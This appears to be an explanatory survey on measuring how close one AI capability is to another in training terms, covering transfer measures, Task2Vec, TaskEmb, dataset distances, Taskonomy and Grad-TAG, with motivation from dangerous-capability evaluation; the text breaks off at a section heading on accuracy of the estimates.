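# Measuring how far one AI capability sits from another in training space

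## What does it mean for one capability to be close to another?

In machine learning, two capabilities are close when a model that has one of them needs little further training to gain the other. A capability here is what a model can do when it tries and someone prompts it well. Researchers first took up the question for engineering reasons. A network trained to find cats and dogs in pictures is sometimes, but not always, a good starting point for one that detects tumours in mammograms. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) observed in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* that nobody could yet predict when it would be.

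The question also matters for safety. Suppose a company trains a model to answer biology questions, or to write and repair software. The company doesn't want the model to gain a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to help substantially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. After the training, the company wants to know whether a little more training would produce such a capability.

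The worry has a recent precedent in Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at attacking software. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. The skill followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing security flaws. This is a developer's explanation of its own model without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish how much each kind of training contributed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether unsafe capabilities can arise from benign data in practice as an open question.

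### What training does to a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible continuation. Training adjusts the parameters so that the right answers get higher probabilities.

The loss measures how badly the model is doing. In the form that Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use, the loss on a single example is

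loss = −log₂ (probability the model gave to the correct answer)

and its unit is the bit. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and at certainty it is zero.

The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training program computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of each step.

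Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining on a broad collection of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so a training step that lowers the loss on French reading also changes the model's answers in Portuguese. Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and researchers call it negative transfer when performance drops.

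### Ability and willingness

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which complicates any test of capability. A cookery assistant trained to decline every question about geography would score zero on a geography quiz. If someone then fine-tuned it on restaurant reviews and the habit of declining wore off, its score might jump to 90 percent. The fine-tuning would have removed the refusals but left the model's capability in geography unchanged.

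Real safeguards weaken in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that even benign fine-tuning has brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. So if a model's score on a test of hazardous capabilities rises after biology training, the increase may come from greater knowledge or from fewer refusals. To isolate the change in ability, the developer has to eliminate refusals from the tests run both before and after training.

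The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switches safeguards off for this sort of reason. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a trial in which two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. AISI warned that these results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. The results show what the models are able to do, which is what we need to know to measure the distance between capabilities.

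### Four readings of "distance"

The word "distance" can refer to at least four measurements, and they need not agree.

Two capabilities can be called close if their training data are similar. This takes the least compute to measure, because no model has to be trained. French and Portuguese share an alphabet, many word roots and much of their grammar, so by this measure reading one looks close to reading the other. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) offers some support, finding that languages with a common script or family tend to help each other more in training. But it also found English among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and Hebrew for 11 of them, which similarity alone would hardly predict. Raw data also contain many details irrelevant to the task, such as foliage and background objects in photographs (*Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*,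 2018). And comparing two datasets gives the same result for every model, however much that model has already learned.

A researcher can instead compare trained weights, measuring how far apart they are after training on different tasks or how far fine-tuning has moved them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well such measurements predict forgetting in a small network. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Three measures of weight change accounted for between 34 and 58 percent of the variation in how much of the clothing task it forgot. The network sometimes kept its skill at that task after a large change and lost some of it after a small one.

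The shift in the network's output probabilities on the new task did much better, accounting for 96 percent, though only 71 percent in the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between output shift and forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger shifts on one dataset often went with less forgetting, though each comparison had only six data points. These results are all about losing an old skill and may not apply to gaining a new one.

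A more useful way to measure distance with weights is to take the length of the path they follow while the task changes gradually from the old one to the new. Gao and Chaudhari (2020) did this in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* and found that, in image classification, the length correlated strongly with the difficulty of fine-tuning.

Immediate transfer is more direct: fine-tune a model on one task and test it on another with no further training. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, did this with 13 visual tasks, including counting objects and judging depth. Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks, so they divided each gain by the room left for improvement:

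score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

In one illustration with a ceiling of 95 percent, a rise from 90 to 93 percent closes 60 percent of the remaining gap, while a rise from 40 to 50 percent closes only 18 percent. Immediate transfer has the advantage of describing a real model's performance, but it covers only what the model can do at that moment.

Closeness can mean how much more training a given model needs to reach a set level on the target task, measured in examples, training steps, tokens, computation or bits. This meaning matters most for safety, because the danger often lies in what someone could do next. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer can't withdraw the copies. Even if a model is closed, its developer's next round of training may accidentally bring it to that level.

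The other measurements can miss how much more data and computation a model needs to gain an ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that two models may perform identically before fine-tuning even though one has a latent ability and the other lacks it. The latent ability may surface with so little data and computation that people with limited resources could bring it out, whereas an absent ability has to be taught. The amount of training still needed generally matters more than present ability, but present ability is more urgent when people can use a model only through a company's servers and can't fine-tune it.

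The amount of training still needed is also the most awkward of these quantities to measure. The direct way to measure it is to do the training, which for a dangerous capability means creating that capability. The unit matters too, because a count of training steps doesn't show how hard the training examples are to write. A hundred examples that any fluent reader could write are a lower barrier than a hundred that only a few specialists could write.

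### An example with Portuguese

Suppose two models, A and B, both score 40 percent on a test of Portuguese reading, and the goal is 80 percent. Both go through the same French training. A researcher then tests them again and counts how many Portuguese examples each needs to reach the goal.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese score before French training | 40% | 40% |
| Portuguese score after French training | 55% | 40% |
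| Portuguese examples still needed to reach 80% | 900 | 100 |

A is closer to Portuguese when measured by immediate transfer, since it gained 15 points, or a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, while B gained nothing. B is much closer when measured by the training still needed, since it requires a ninth as many examples as A. The two tie on data similarity because the French and Portuguese texts are the same in both cases. Either model could be closer in weight distance, and the table doesn't show which.

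A may have known little Portuguese and learned enough related words from French to guess the easier answers, but still had most of the grammar to learn. B may have seen plenty of Portuguese in pretraining but never questions in the test's format. Training on French wouldn't have taught B that format, but a hundred examples would have been enough.

The ranking also depends on the required score, so "closer" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies that score. If it were 50 percent, A would already have passed it and B would not.

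The table leaves out how many Portuguese examples A and B needed before the French training, and without those numbers we can't tell what that training did. Suppose A originally needed 1,000 examples and B needed 100. Then the French training reduced the number A needed by 100 and made no difference to B. B is nearer to the goal, but not because of the French training. Similarly, if the company with the biology model wants to know whether its training brought a dangerous capability closer, it has to compare how much further training the capability required before and after. The second figure is enough if the company only wants to know how far its model is from that capability now, whatever the cause.

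### Direction, starting point and method

The distance between two tasks usually depends on which one the model starts from, unlike distance on a map. A model that reads only French must learn Portuguese to read both languages, but a model that reads both already reads French.

Achille and colleagues built this asymmetry into their definition. They represent each task by the simplest models that solve it well, and define the distance from task 1 to task 2 as

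d(1 → 2) = max over p₁ of [ min over p₂ of K(p₂ | p₁) ]

Here p₁ is a good solution to task 1, p₂ is a good solution to task 2, and K(p₂ | p₁) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces p₂ when given p₁. The minimum selects the p₂ that is easiest to reach from p₁. Because the maximum is taken over p₁, the distance is short only if every good solution to task 1 is close to a good solution to task 2. K is very hard to work with in practice, so for real networks the researchers used a measure of the information in the weights instead.

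Languages show a similar asymmetry. Longpre and colleagues trained models on text that was half in one language and half in another, and counted the tokens each needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion. A bilingual model needs twice as many if the second language has no effect, since only half its text is in the target language. It needs fewer if the second language helps and more if it interferes. Across 38 languages, the benefit from one language to another had almost no correlation with the benefit in reverse (r = −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, while Chinese and Farsi did not. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals, and their models learned both languages at once instead of one after the other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the distance between two capabilities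 is the same in both directions. If a model with a dangerous capability learns a harmless one quickly, that is no evidence that a model with the harmless one would learn the dangerous one quickly.

The distance between two capabilities depends as much on the starting model and the training method as on the tasks themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, each in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but the supervised models lost far more of their performance on unrelated tests. Two models with the same mathematics score can therefore be at quite different distances from another task, so "a model trained on mathematics" is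 not a specific enough starting point for measuring distance.

The better starting point can change as training goes on. When Longpre and colleagues trained models for a single language, those that began from an existing multilingual model were ahead at first. Models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, so the multilingual model was the nearer start only for training budgets below that crossover point.

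Finally, two capabilities may be close by some measure even though ordinary training can't get from one to the other. Ordinary training takes small steps, each chosen to improve the current model, and it can get stuck when the way to a good solution first leads through worse ones. Achille and colleagues describe tasks like this, and for neural networks they treat the distance as a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer, which may be far higher. A training run gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed. If it reaches the target with 900 examples, then 900 are enough, but better data or a better method might need fewer.

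## How do task embeddings measure the similarity of tasks?

Measuring how well training on each of 33 tasks prepares a model for each of the others takes 1,056 experiments, one for every ordered pair. A task embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a task, is meant to avoid most of that work. Once a researcher has an embedding for each task, comparing any two takes only a little arithmetic.

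The best-known task embedding method is Task2Vec, which Achille, Maji and colleagues introduced for image classification in *TASK2VEC* (2019). Its embeddings only describe tasks so that people can compare them. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the term now has a second meaning. In recent work on language models, a task embedding is often a vector that researchers insert into a model's internal activations so that it performs a task without a special prompt.

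### From a dataset to a list of numbers

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns a picture into a set of measurements, and the classifier on top turns those measurements into a probability for each label. The extractor contains many filters, which are small groups of weights that each respond to some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Task2Vec measures how much each filter matters to a task:

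1. Take a probe network, whose filters stay the same for every task. The usual choice was a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. Fit a new classifier on top of it, using the task's labelled pictures, and leave the filters alone.
3. Compute the Fisher information of each weight in the filters.
4. Average the results within each filter, which leaves one number per filter.

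The list of Fisher values has the same length whether a task has two labels or a hundred. Every task must use the same probe network because Fisher values from different networks aren't comparable.

Fisher information measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on a weight. For the weight wᵢ it is

Fᵢ = average of [ ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ ]²

Here x is a picture from the task's dataset and p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the label y. The average counts each label in proportion to that probability. The expression in brackets is the rate at which the log-probability changes as the weight changes. Apart from its sign and scale, this is the gradient of the loss for one example. If Fᵢ is close to zero, a small change to the weight hardly affects the predictions, so the task depends little on that weight. For a task like telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, a filter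 that responds to red should have a high value and one that responds to stripes a low value.

The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, that would be a trillion entries, so Task2Vec keeps only the diagonal, which holds the Fᵢ above. This ignores interactions between filters.

Computing even the diagonal directly gave noisy results when a task had few examples. Achille and colleagues therefore added random noise to the weights and used training to find how much noise each filter could tolerate before the predictions suffered. A filter that tolerates little noise has high Fisher information. When a task has too few examples, this estimate falls back towards a fixed default called the trivial embedding, so the task's embedding is much like that of a task with nothing to learn.

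Pictures near the boundary between two labels contribute the most to a task's embedding. In a simple network with a yes-or-no task, each picture's contribution contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Tasks that are hard for the probe network therefore get larger values overall.

The Task2Vec embedding depends on a task's labels as well as its images. Achille and colleagues tested this on clothing photographs, using the same images for every task and changing only the labels. An embedding built from the images alone put every task in one uninformative cluster, while Task2Vec placed recognising jeans close to recognising denim and ripped clothing.

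### From two lists to a distance

Straight-line distance between two lists would work badly, because some filters have far larger Fisher values than others and would swamp the rest. Task2Vec first divides each value by the sum of the two tasks' values for that filter. It then takes the cosine distance:

d_sym(a, b) = 1 − cos( F_a / (F_a + F_b), F_b / (F_a + F_b) )

The cosine compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths, and it is 1 when the lists point the same way.

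Suppose a probe network had only two filters, with Fisher values (4, 1) for task a and (1, 1) for task b. The sums are 5 and 2. The normalised lists are (4/5, 1/2) = (0.8, 0.5) and (1/5, 1/2) = (0.2, 0.5), which gives

cos = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (√(0.8² + 0.5²) × √(0.2² + 0.5²)) = 0.41 / 0.508 ≈ 0.81

and a distance of about 0.19. Now suppose the first filter's values were a thousand times larger on both tasks, (4000, 1) and (1000, 1). The normalised lists would be the same, so the distance would still be 0.19. Without the normalisation, the cosine distance would be practically zero, as the second filter would no longer count.

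This distance agreed fairly well with biological relatedness. When each task was to tell apart the species within one order of animals or plants, tasks for closely related orders tended to have similar embeddings. The match was imperfect, partly because telling species apart may require quite different features in related groups.

The symmetric distance is less suitable for deciding which trained model to start from. A network that has learned a broad and difficult task is often a better start than one that has learned a similar but simple task. Achille and colleagues therefore subtracted a term for the complexity of the source:

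d_asym(a → b) = d_sym(a, b) − α × d_sym(a, trivial embedding)

They set α to 0.15 because that worked best in their experiments. Suppose one source, a general photograph task, is 0.25 from the target and 0.80 from the trivial embedding, while a narrow source is 0.20 from both. The general source scores 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13 and the narrow one scores 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The general source ranks first although the narrow one is more similar to the target. Scores can be negative, so they aren't distances in the strict sense.

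### How well Task2Vec chose a starting model

The experiments covered 1,460 tasks, mostly recognising species or clothing attributes. The researchers fine-tuned networks on some of these tasks to produce "expert" feature extractors. They then fitted classifiers on top of the experts for other tasks and compared the errors to find the best expert for each task and how much worse the one chosen using Task2Vec was. For the species tasks, they excluded any expert trained on the same data as the task.

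| How the expert was chosen | Extra error, species tasks | Extra error, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | 30% | 76% |
| Symmetric Task2Vec distance | 43% | 40% |
| Asymmetric Task2Vec distance | 10% | 29% |

Similarity alone was a poor guide to transfer on the species tasks. Picking the most similar expert gave an error 43 percent higher than that of the best available expert, which was worse than always using the general network regardless of the task. Correcting for complexity reduced the extra error to 10 percent. The researchers say that experts trained on very similar tasks may be too simple to transfer well.

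The choice of probe network mattered about as much. When the probe was an older design called VGG, the asymmetric version's extra error on the species tasks rose to 38 percent, again worse than always using the general network. On the ten tasks with the most data, the extra error was only 5 percent with VGG and zero with the standard probe, so much of the extra error came from embeddings computed from too few pictures.

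They also added a learned correction for each expert, based on how well it had done on other tasks. This lowered the extra error a little further, to 7 percent on the species tasks and 28 percent on the mixed ones. So an expert's usefulness depends on more than the task it was trained for, though the effect was small in these tests.

### TextEmb and TaskEmb

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, applied the idea to language. They used 33 datasets, with eleven each for classifying or scoring sentences, answering questions, and labelling the words in a sentence (by part of speech, for instance). For each pair of tasks, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, on the source task and then on the target task. They compared its score on the target with that of a BERT fine-tuned on the target alone. They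 repeated this with only 1,000 examples for the target task, and then with only 1,000 examples for each of the two tasks.

"Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks" presents two embeddings. The first, TextEmb, averages the final-layer representations of all the tokens in a task's texts, using BERT without fine-tuning. It doesn't use the labels, so it mainly reflects what kind of text the task contains. Tasks built from the same collection of newspaper sentences ended up close together, whatever the model had to predict about them.

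TaskEmb follows Task2Vec. It computes the diagonal of the Fisher information for many components of BERT, ranks the source tasks by cosine similarity for each component, and merges the rankings. Unlike Task2Vec, it uses the dataset's true labels in the average instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. This variant, called the empirical Fisher information, takes less computation. Vu and colleagues also fine-tuned all of BERT on each task before computing the Fisher information, whereas Task2Vec keeps the filters fixed. In theory, this makes the embeddings less comparable, but it predicted transfer better when data were scarce. TaskEmb put two part-of-speech tasks near each other even though their texts came from different sources, so it captured something about the task itself.

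The researchers scored each embedding by where it ranked the source task that actually helped most. The table gives that task's average rank among 32 candidates when both tasks had all their data. A random order would give an average rank of 16.5. The number in brackets is NDCG, a score for the whole ranking that gives most weight to the top places and is 100 for a perfect order.

| Ranking method | Classification targets | Question-answering targets | Word-labelling targets |
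|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the source dataset | 8.5 (74.7) | 13.8 (63.5) | 19.2 (91.6) |
| TextEmb | 13.1 (71.3) | 6.8 (79.7) | 10.4 (95.3) |
| TaskEmb | 6.2 (76.7) | 6.5 (81.6) | 9.6 (95.2) |
| TextEmb and TaskEmb combined | 5.6 (78.0) | 5.4 (82.5) | 9.6 (95.2) |

TaskEmb was clearly better than chance, but on average it ranked five or more tasks above the best source. Its high NDCG scores for word labelling are weak evidence that it ranks sources well, because almost any source gave nearly the same result on those tasks.

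Dataset size is a strong baseline for one that takes no computation. It beat TextEmb on classification. Among only the ten other question-answering tasks, it tied with TaskEmb, with both ranking the best source task 3.2 on average. With only 1,000 target examples, size did slightly better, at 2.3 against 2.5. It failed when the candidates included other kinds of tasks, and it didn't help with word labelling, where most datasets are about the same size.

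The embeddings were most useful when the target task had little data, which is also when transfer had the largest effect. The best source task of the same kind raised the target score by an average of 5 percent with full data and 47 percent with 1,000 target examples. With 1,000 target examples, TaskEmb gave the best source for word-labelling tasks an average rank of 4.4 out of 32, compared with 20.3 when sources were ranked by dataset size. When the sources also had only 1,000 examples, the average rank TaskEmb gave the best source for classification tasks worsened to 11.6.

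TextEmb and TaskEmb both failed to predict some large transfer effects. For example, training on part-of-speech tagging greatly improved BERT's results on DROP, a test of reasoning about paragraphs, when DROP data were scarce. Nothing about the two tasks suggests this would happen. Such failures make it hard to use embeddings to rule out transfer.

### Cheaper estimates and noisy rankings

Task2Vec (2019) and TaskEmb (2020) were built on models that are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the method, and a recent improvement reduces the computation it needs. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the most common training algorithms already store something very similar to the diagonal Fisher information. Adam, for example, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every weight, which it uses to adjust the size of its steps. Li and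 colleagues used this average, which they call the Squisher, in place of the Fisher values.

The two quantities differ because the Fisher calculation squares each example's gradient and then adds up the squares, whereas Adam averages the gradients of a batch and then squares the result. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the mean of the squares is 9 but the square of the mean is 0. Apart from a scale factor, such differences cancel out on average when labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, but not when they are the dataset's true labels. Adam's running average also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

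This seems to matter little in practice. Li and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on its 22 classification and question-answering tasks, using BERT models they fine-tuned themselves. Computing the Fisher information took them more than 14 hours, while loading the Squisher took less than a tenth of a second. Among 21 candidates, the Squisher gave the best source an average rank of 6.7 for classification and 5.8 for question answering, where lower is better and chance would give 11. The Fisher values gave 9 and 8, and dataset size did no better than chance, at 11.6 and 10.8. By NDCG, the Squisher did better on classification and the Fisher values did better on question answering. Only someone who has the training program's stored state can save this time, and developers rarely publish that state with a model.

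The repetition also shows that these rankings are fragile. In the original test, TaskEmb ranked the best of ten question-answering sources at 3.2 on average. In the repetition, the Fisher values ranked it at 5.3, barely better than the 5.5 of a random order, although the NDCG for the whole ranking was slightly higher. Li and colleagues note that many sources produce similar results. Which source comes out best is therefore partly luck, and an embedding can't be expected to predict it.

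Embeddings that a model learns during training can vary even more. In *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, Sileo and Moens (2021) trained one model on 101 language tasks at once, and it learned a list of 32 numbers for each task. They then repeated the training and compared each task's ten nearest neighbours in the two runs. The overlap, counted as shared neighbours divided by all the neighbours in either list, ranged from 10 to 26 percent depending on the type of task, or roughly two to four shared neighbours out of ten. Broad groups such as sentiment analysis did form clusters, but for most tasks the exact neighbours depended heavily on the run. Fisher embeddings are calculated differently and may be steadier, though the worsening from 3.2 to 5.3 is a reason for doubt.

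### Comparing the datasets directly

Some researchers have tried to do without a probe network. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance. If two datasets are pictured as piles of earth, with labelled examples as the earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

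The difficulty is to say how far apart two labels are when the datasets have none in common. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi represent each label by the distribution of all the examples that carry it. In the version they mostly used, the cost of matching an example x with label y to an example x′ with label y′ is

cost = √( distance(x, x′)² + W(y, y′)² )

where W(y, y′) is itself a Wasserstein distance, between the examples labelled y and those labelled y′. The distance between the datasets is the average cost under the cheapest overall matching.

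Suppose the only feature is a fruit's size. One dataset has a plum of size 3, and its plums average 2. The other has an apricot of size 5, and its apricots average 6 with the same spread. The two fruits differ in size by 2, and their labels differ by 4, the difference between the averages. The distance between this plum and this apricot is therefore √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested the measure on five sets of small images, two of digits and one each of letters, Japanese characters and clothing. The smaller the distance between two sets, the more pretraining on one helped with the other, and the correlation was strong. The correlation also held for sorting texts into categories, although there they needed BERT to turn the sentences into vectors first, so the measure again depended on a model. Surprisingly, one of the digit sets was closer to the letters than to the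 other digits, and a network pretrained on letters was the best starting point for it.

The calculation is slow for large collections because every pair of datasets needs its own matching. *Wasserstein Task Embedding for Measuring Task Similarities* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each dataset with one fixed reference and stores the result as a vector, so 33 datasets need 33 matchings rather than 528. On digits and similar images, the resulting distances had a correlation of 0.91 with those from pairwise matching, and on three groups of image tasks they also correlated with transfer. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes this method as still slow and proposes a faster variant.

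Neither measure takes the model into account, and Alvarez-Melis and Fusi left it out on purpose. Both measures also give the same distance in either direction, whereas transfer between two languages in *ATLAS* can differ by direction.

### Comparing only the labels

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, used even less information. They assume that two tasks label the same pictures, and they ignore the pictures. If Z is the source label and Y the target label, their measure is the conditional entropy

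H(Y | Z) = − Σ P(y, z) log₂ [ P(y, z) / P(z) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and P is the fraction of pictures with those labels. It is the average number of bits still needed to state the target label once the source label is known.

A dataset might contain equal numbers of photographs of mallards, teals, robins and wrens. If the source task is to name the species and the target task is to say whether the bird is a duck, the species determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is 0 bits. If the tasks are swapped, knowing whether a bird is a duck leaves two equally likely species, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure depends on which task is the source.

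It also comes with a proof. Suppose someone keeps the feature extractor from the source task and fits the best possible new classifier on top. Then, on the training data,

loss on target ≤ loss on source + H(Y | Z)

In the bird example, a network that names the species with a loss of 0.2 bits can recognise ducks with a loss of at most 0.2 bits. Because this is only an upper bound, a high entropy doesn't imply a high loss. The extractor may have learned features beyond those needed to predict the source labels.

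Tran and colleagues tested the measure, conditional entropy, on 437 tasks about attributes of faces, animals and birds, and found that it correlated with the error after transfer. One test started with a network trained to recognise people. A person's identity nearly determines whether they are bald, so the conditional entropy for baldness was only 0.026. The transferred network detected baldness with 99.1 percent accuracy, against 99.0 percent for a network trained only for that task. The entropy was higher, at 0.551, for whether someone's mouth is open, because that changes from moment to moment. On that task the transferred network reached 90.1 percent accuracy, against 94.3 percent for the dedicated network.

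However, some of the agreement would have appeared with any source task. A rare attribute like baldness has low entropy, and a classifier can score well on it by nearly always answering "no". Tran and colleagues found that the entropy of a task's labels alone correlated with its error. The comparison with dedicated networks is better evidence because it accounts for each target's difficulty. The measure's main restriction is that both tasks need labels on the same pictures, so it can't compare a task about faces with one about animals.

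### Ranking sources and measuring distance

Nearly all of this evidence is about choosing a helpful source for an ordinary classification or question-answering task. A ranking can be right without showing how far any source is from the target. Suppose the best of ten sources cuts the number of examples a model needs to learn the target task from 1,000 to 990, and the others don't help at all. An embedding that ranks this source first gets a perfect score, even though training on it brings the model hardly any closer to the target. The studies above compared their distances with accuracy or error after a fixed amount of training, not with the number of examples a model still needed to reach a set score.

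The embeddings also carry little information about the particular model. Task2Vec represents a trained model by the task it learned. Models A and B in the Portuguese example would get the same position because both trained on French, although B was much nearer the goal. Affinity scores computed from the fine-tuned models can reflect some of this difference.

Most of these methods require images, labels, probe models or the results of earlier transfer experiments, as *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) points out. The paper instead estimates similarity from written descriptions of the tasks and the names of their classes, to choose among models that handle both images and text. To use Task2Vec or TaskEmb on a dangerous capability, a developer would first have to assemble labelled examples of it.

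## Can transfer between tasks be estimated without training on every pair?

Task affinity measures how much training on one task helps another, or how well a model trained on one task predicts the other's data. It comes from models trained on the tasks themselves, unlike a Task2Vec embedding.

The direct way to get affinity scores is to train a model on each task, test it on all the others, and fill in a table. In this one, with invented numbers, each entry is the change in accuracy in percentage points:

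| Trained on | Tested on recipes | Tested on gardening | Tested on chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | – | +6 | 0 |
| Gardening | +2 | – | 0 |
| Chess | −1 | 0 | – |

This table takes three training runs, one for each row. With 100 tasks it would take 100 runs and 9,900 tests, which is practical for small models. Measuring how easily a model learns gardening after recipes takes more training, because each entry then needs some training of its own. The amount of training grows much faster when researchers want to know about groups of tasks, since recipes and chess together may help with gardening in a way that neither does alone.

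### Taskonomy and the cost of a full table

*Taskonomy* was the first large-scale empirical study of transfer between tasks, according to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In it, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured transfer among 26 visual tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth and recognising the type of room. All the tasks used the same photographs of building interiors, so differences between the pictures couldn't explain differences in transfer.

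Taskonomy first trained a separate network for each task. To measure transfer from a source task to a target task, it froze the part of the source network that turns an image into an internal representation, then trained a small new network to produce the target's answers from that representation. The new network got 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks, so it could do well only if the source network had already extracted the right information in an easily usable form.

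Four of the 26 tasks served only as sources, which left 22 targets with 25 possible sources each, or 550 transfers. Using two sources at once gives 6,600 possible transfers, three give 50,600, and five give more than a million. Zamir and colleagues couldn't train all of these, so they mostly combined the five sources that had done best alone for each target. This would miss a source that helps only in combination with others. They still trained about 3,000 transfers, which took 47,886 hours of GPU time, or more than five years on a single GPU.

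The resulting map reduced the labelled data needed to solve a set of ten tasks by about two thirds, compared with training each one separately, at nearly the same performance. It also contained relationships that people would probably have guessed wrong. Surface direction was a better source for learning depth than depth was for learning surface direction, even though the direction a surface faces can be derived from depth by simple calculus. Transfer through an intermediate task almost never gave a better result than direct transfer.

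The affinities in the map are relative, though. For each target, Zamir and colleagues counted how often one source beat another on test images, and turned the counts into scores that add up to 1 across sources. They did this because errors on different tasks come in different units. But a target that every source helps a lot can end up with the same scores as one that no source helps, so the scores don't measure how close a source is to its target.

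The map barely changed when Zamir and colleagues varied the network design and the amount of data. Its ranking of source tasks also agreed well with results on two other photograph collections (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.82). They still warn that their findings are in principle specific to the models and data they used.

*Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019), an early attempt, estimates transfer between two tasks by comparing the internal representations of networks trained on each. This requires one trained network per task but no further training for each pair.

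### Grad-TAG

In *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024) present Grad-TAG, a method for predicting what training on a combination of tasks would do. They define the affinity between two tasks, such as recipes and gardening, as the test result on the first for a model trained on both. With 100 tasks, measuring every pair directly would mean training 4,950 models. For larger groups, they draw random sets of ten tasks and average the recipe results over the sets that contain both recipes and gardening.

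Grad-TAG replaces most of this training with a calculation:

1. Train one base model on all the tasks together.
2. For every training example, compute the gradient of the base model's output, rather than of its loss.
3. Compress each gradient to a short list of numbers.
4. For each combination of tasks, use the compressed gradients to estimate which weights the model would have reached if it had trained further on just those tasks.
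5. Test the model with those estimated weights on each task in the combination.

The fourth step relies on a linear approximation. If θ stands for the base model's weights and W for the weights after fine-tuning, then the output for an example x is roughly

output with W ≈ output with θ + g(x) · (W − θ)

where g(x) is the gradient. The dot means that each weight's change is multiplied by its entry in the gradient and the products are added up. Suppose a model has two weights, its output for some example is 0.5, and the gradient is (2, −1). If fine-tuning raises the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, the estimated output is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. No one has to run the fine-tuned model to get this number.

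For tasks with yes-or-no answers, finding the best W now becomes a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels from a set of features by fitting a coefficient to each one. Here the features are the gradients and the coefficients are the changes in the weights. Fitting this regression takes far less compute than training a network, and the same gradients can be reused for every combination of tasks.

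The gradients are too long to use directly, because each has one entry per weight. In the main experiment the network had 683,370 weights. Li, Sharma and Zhang multiply each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers, which shortens it to 200 entries. A mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such random compression roughly preserves the relations between the vectors, and the length it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. They use it to prove that

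training loss of the estimate ≤ lowest achievable training loss + 2δ + 4GDε

where δ is the average error of the linear approximation, G is the largest length of any gradient, D is how far the weights may move, and ε is the error from compression. The bound is about loss on the training data. Affinity depends on test results, so how well Grad-TAG estimates it is a matter for experiment.

### How accurate the estimates are

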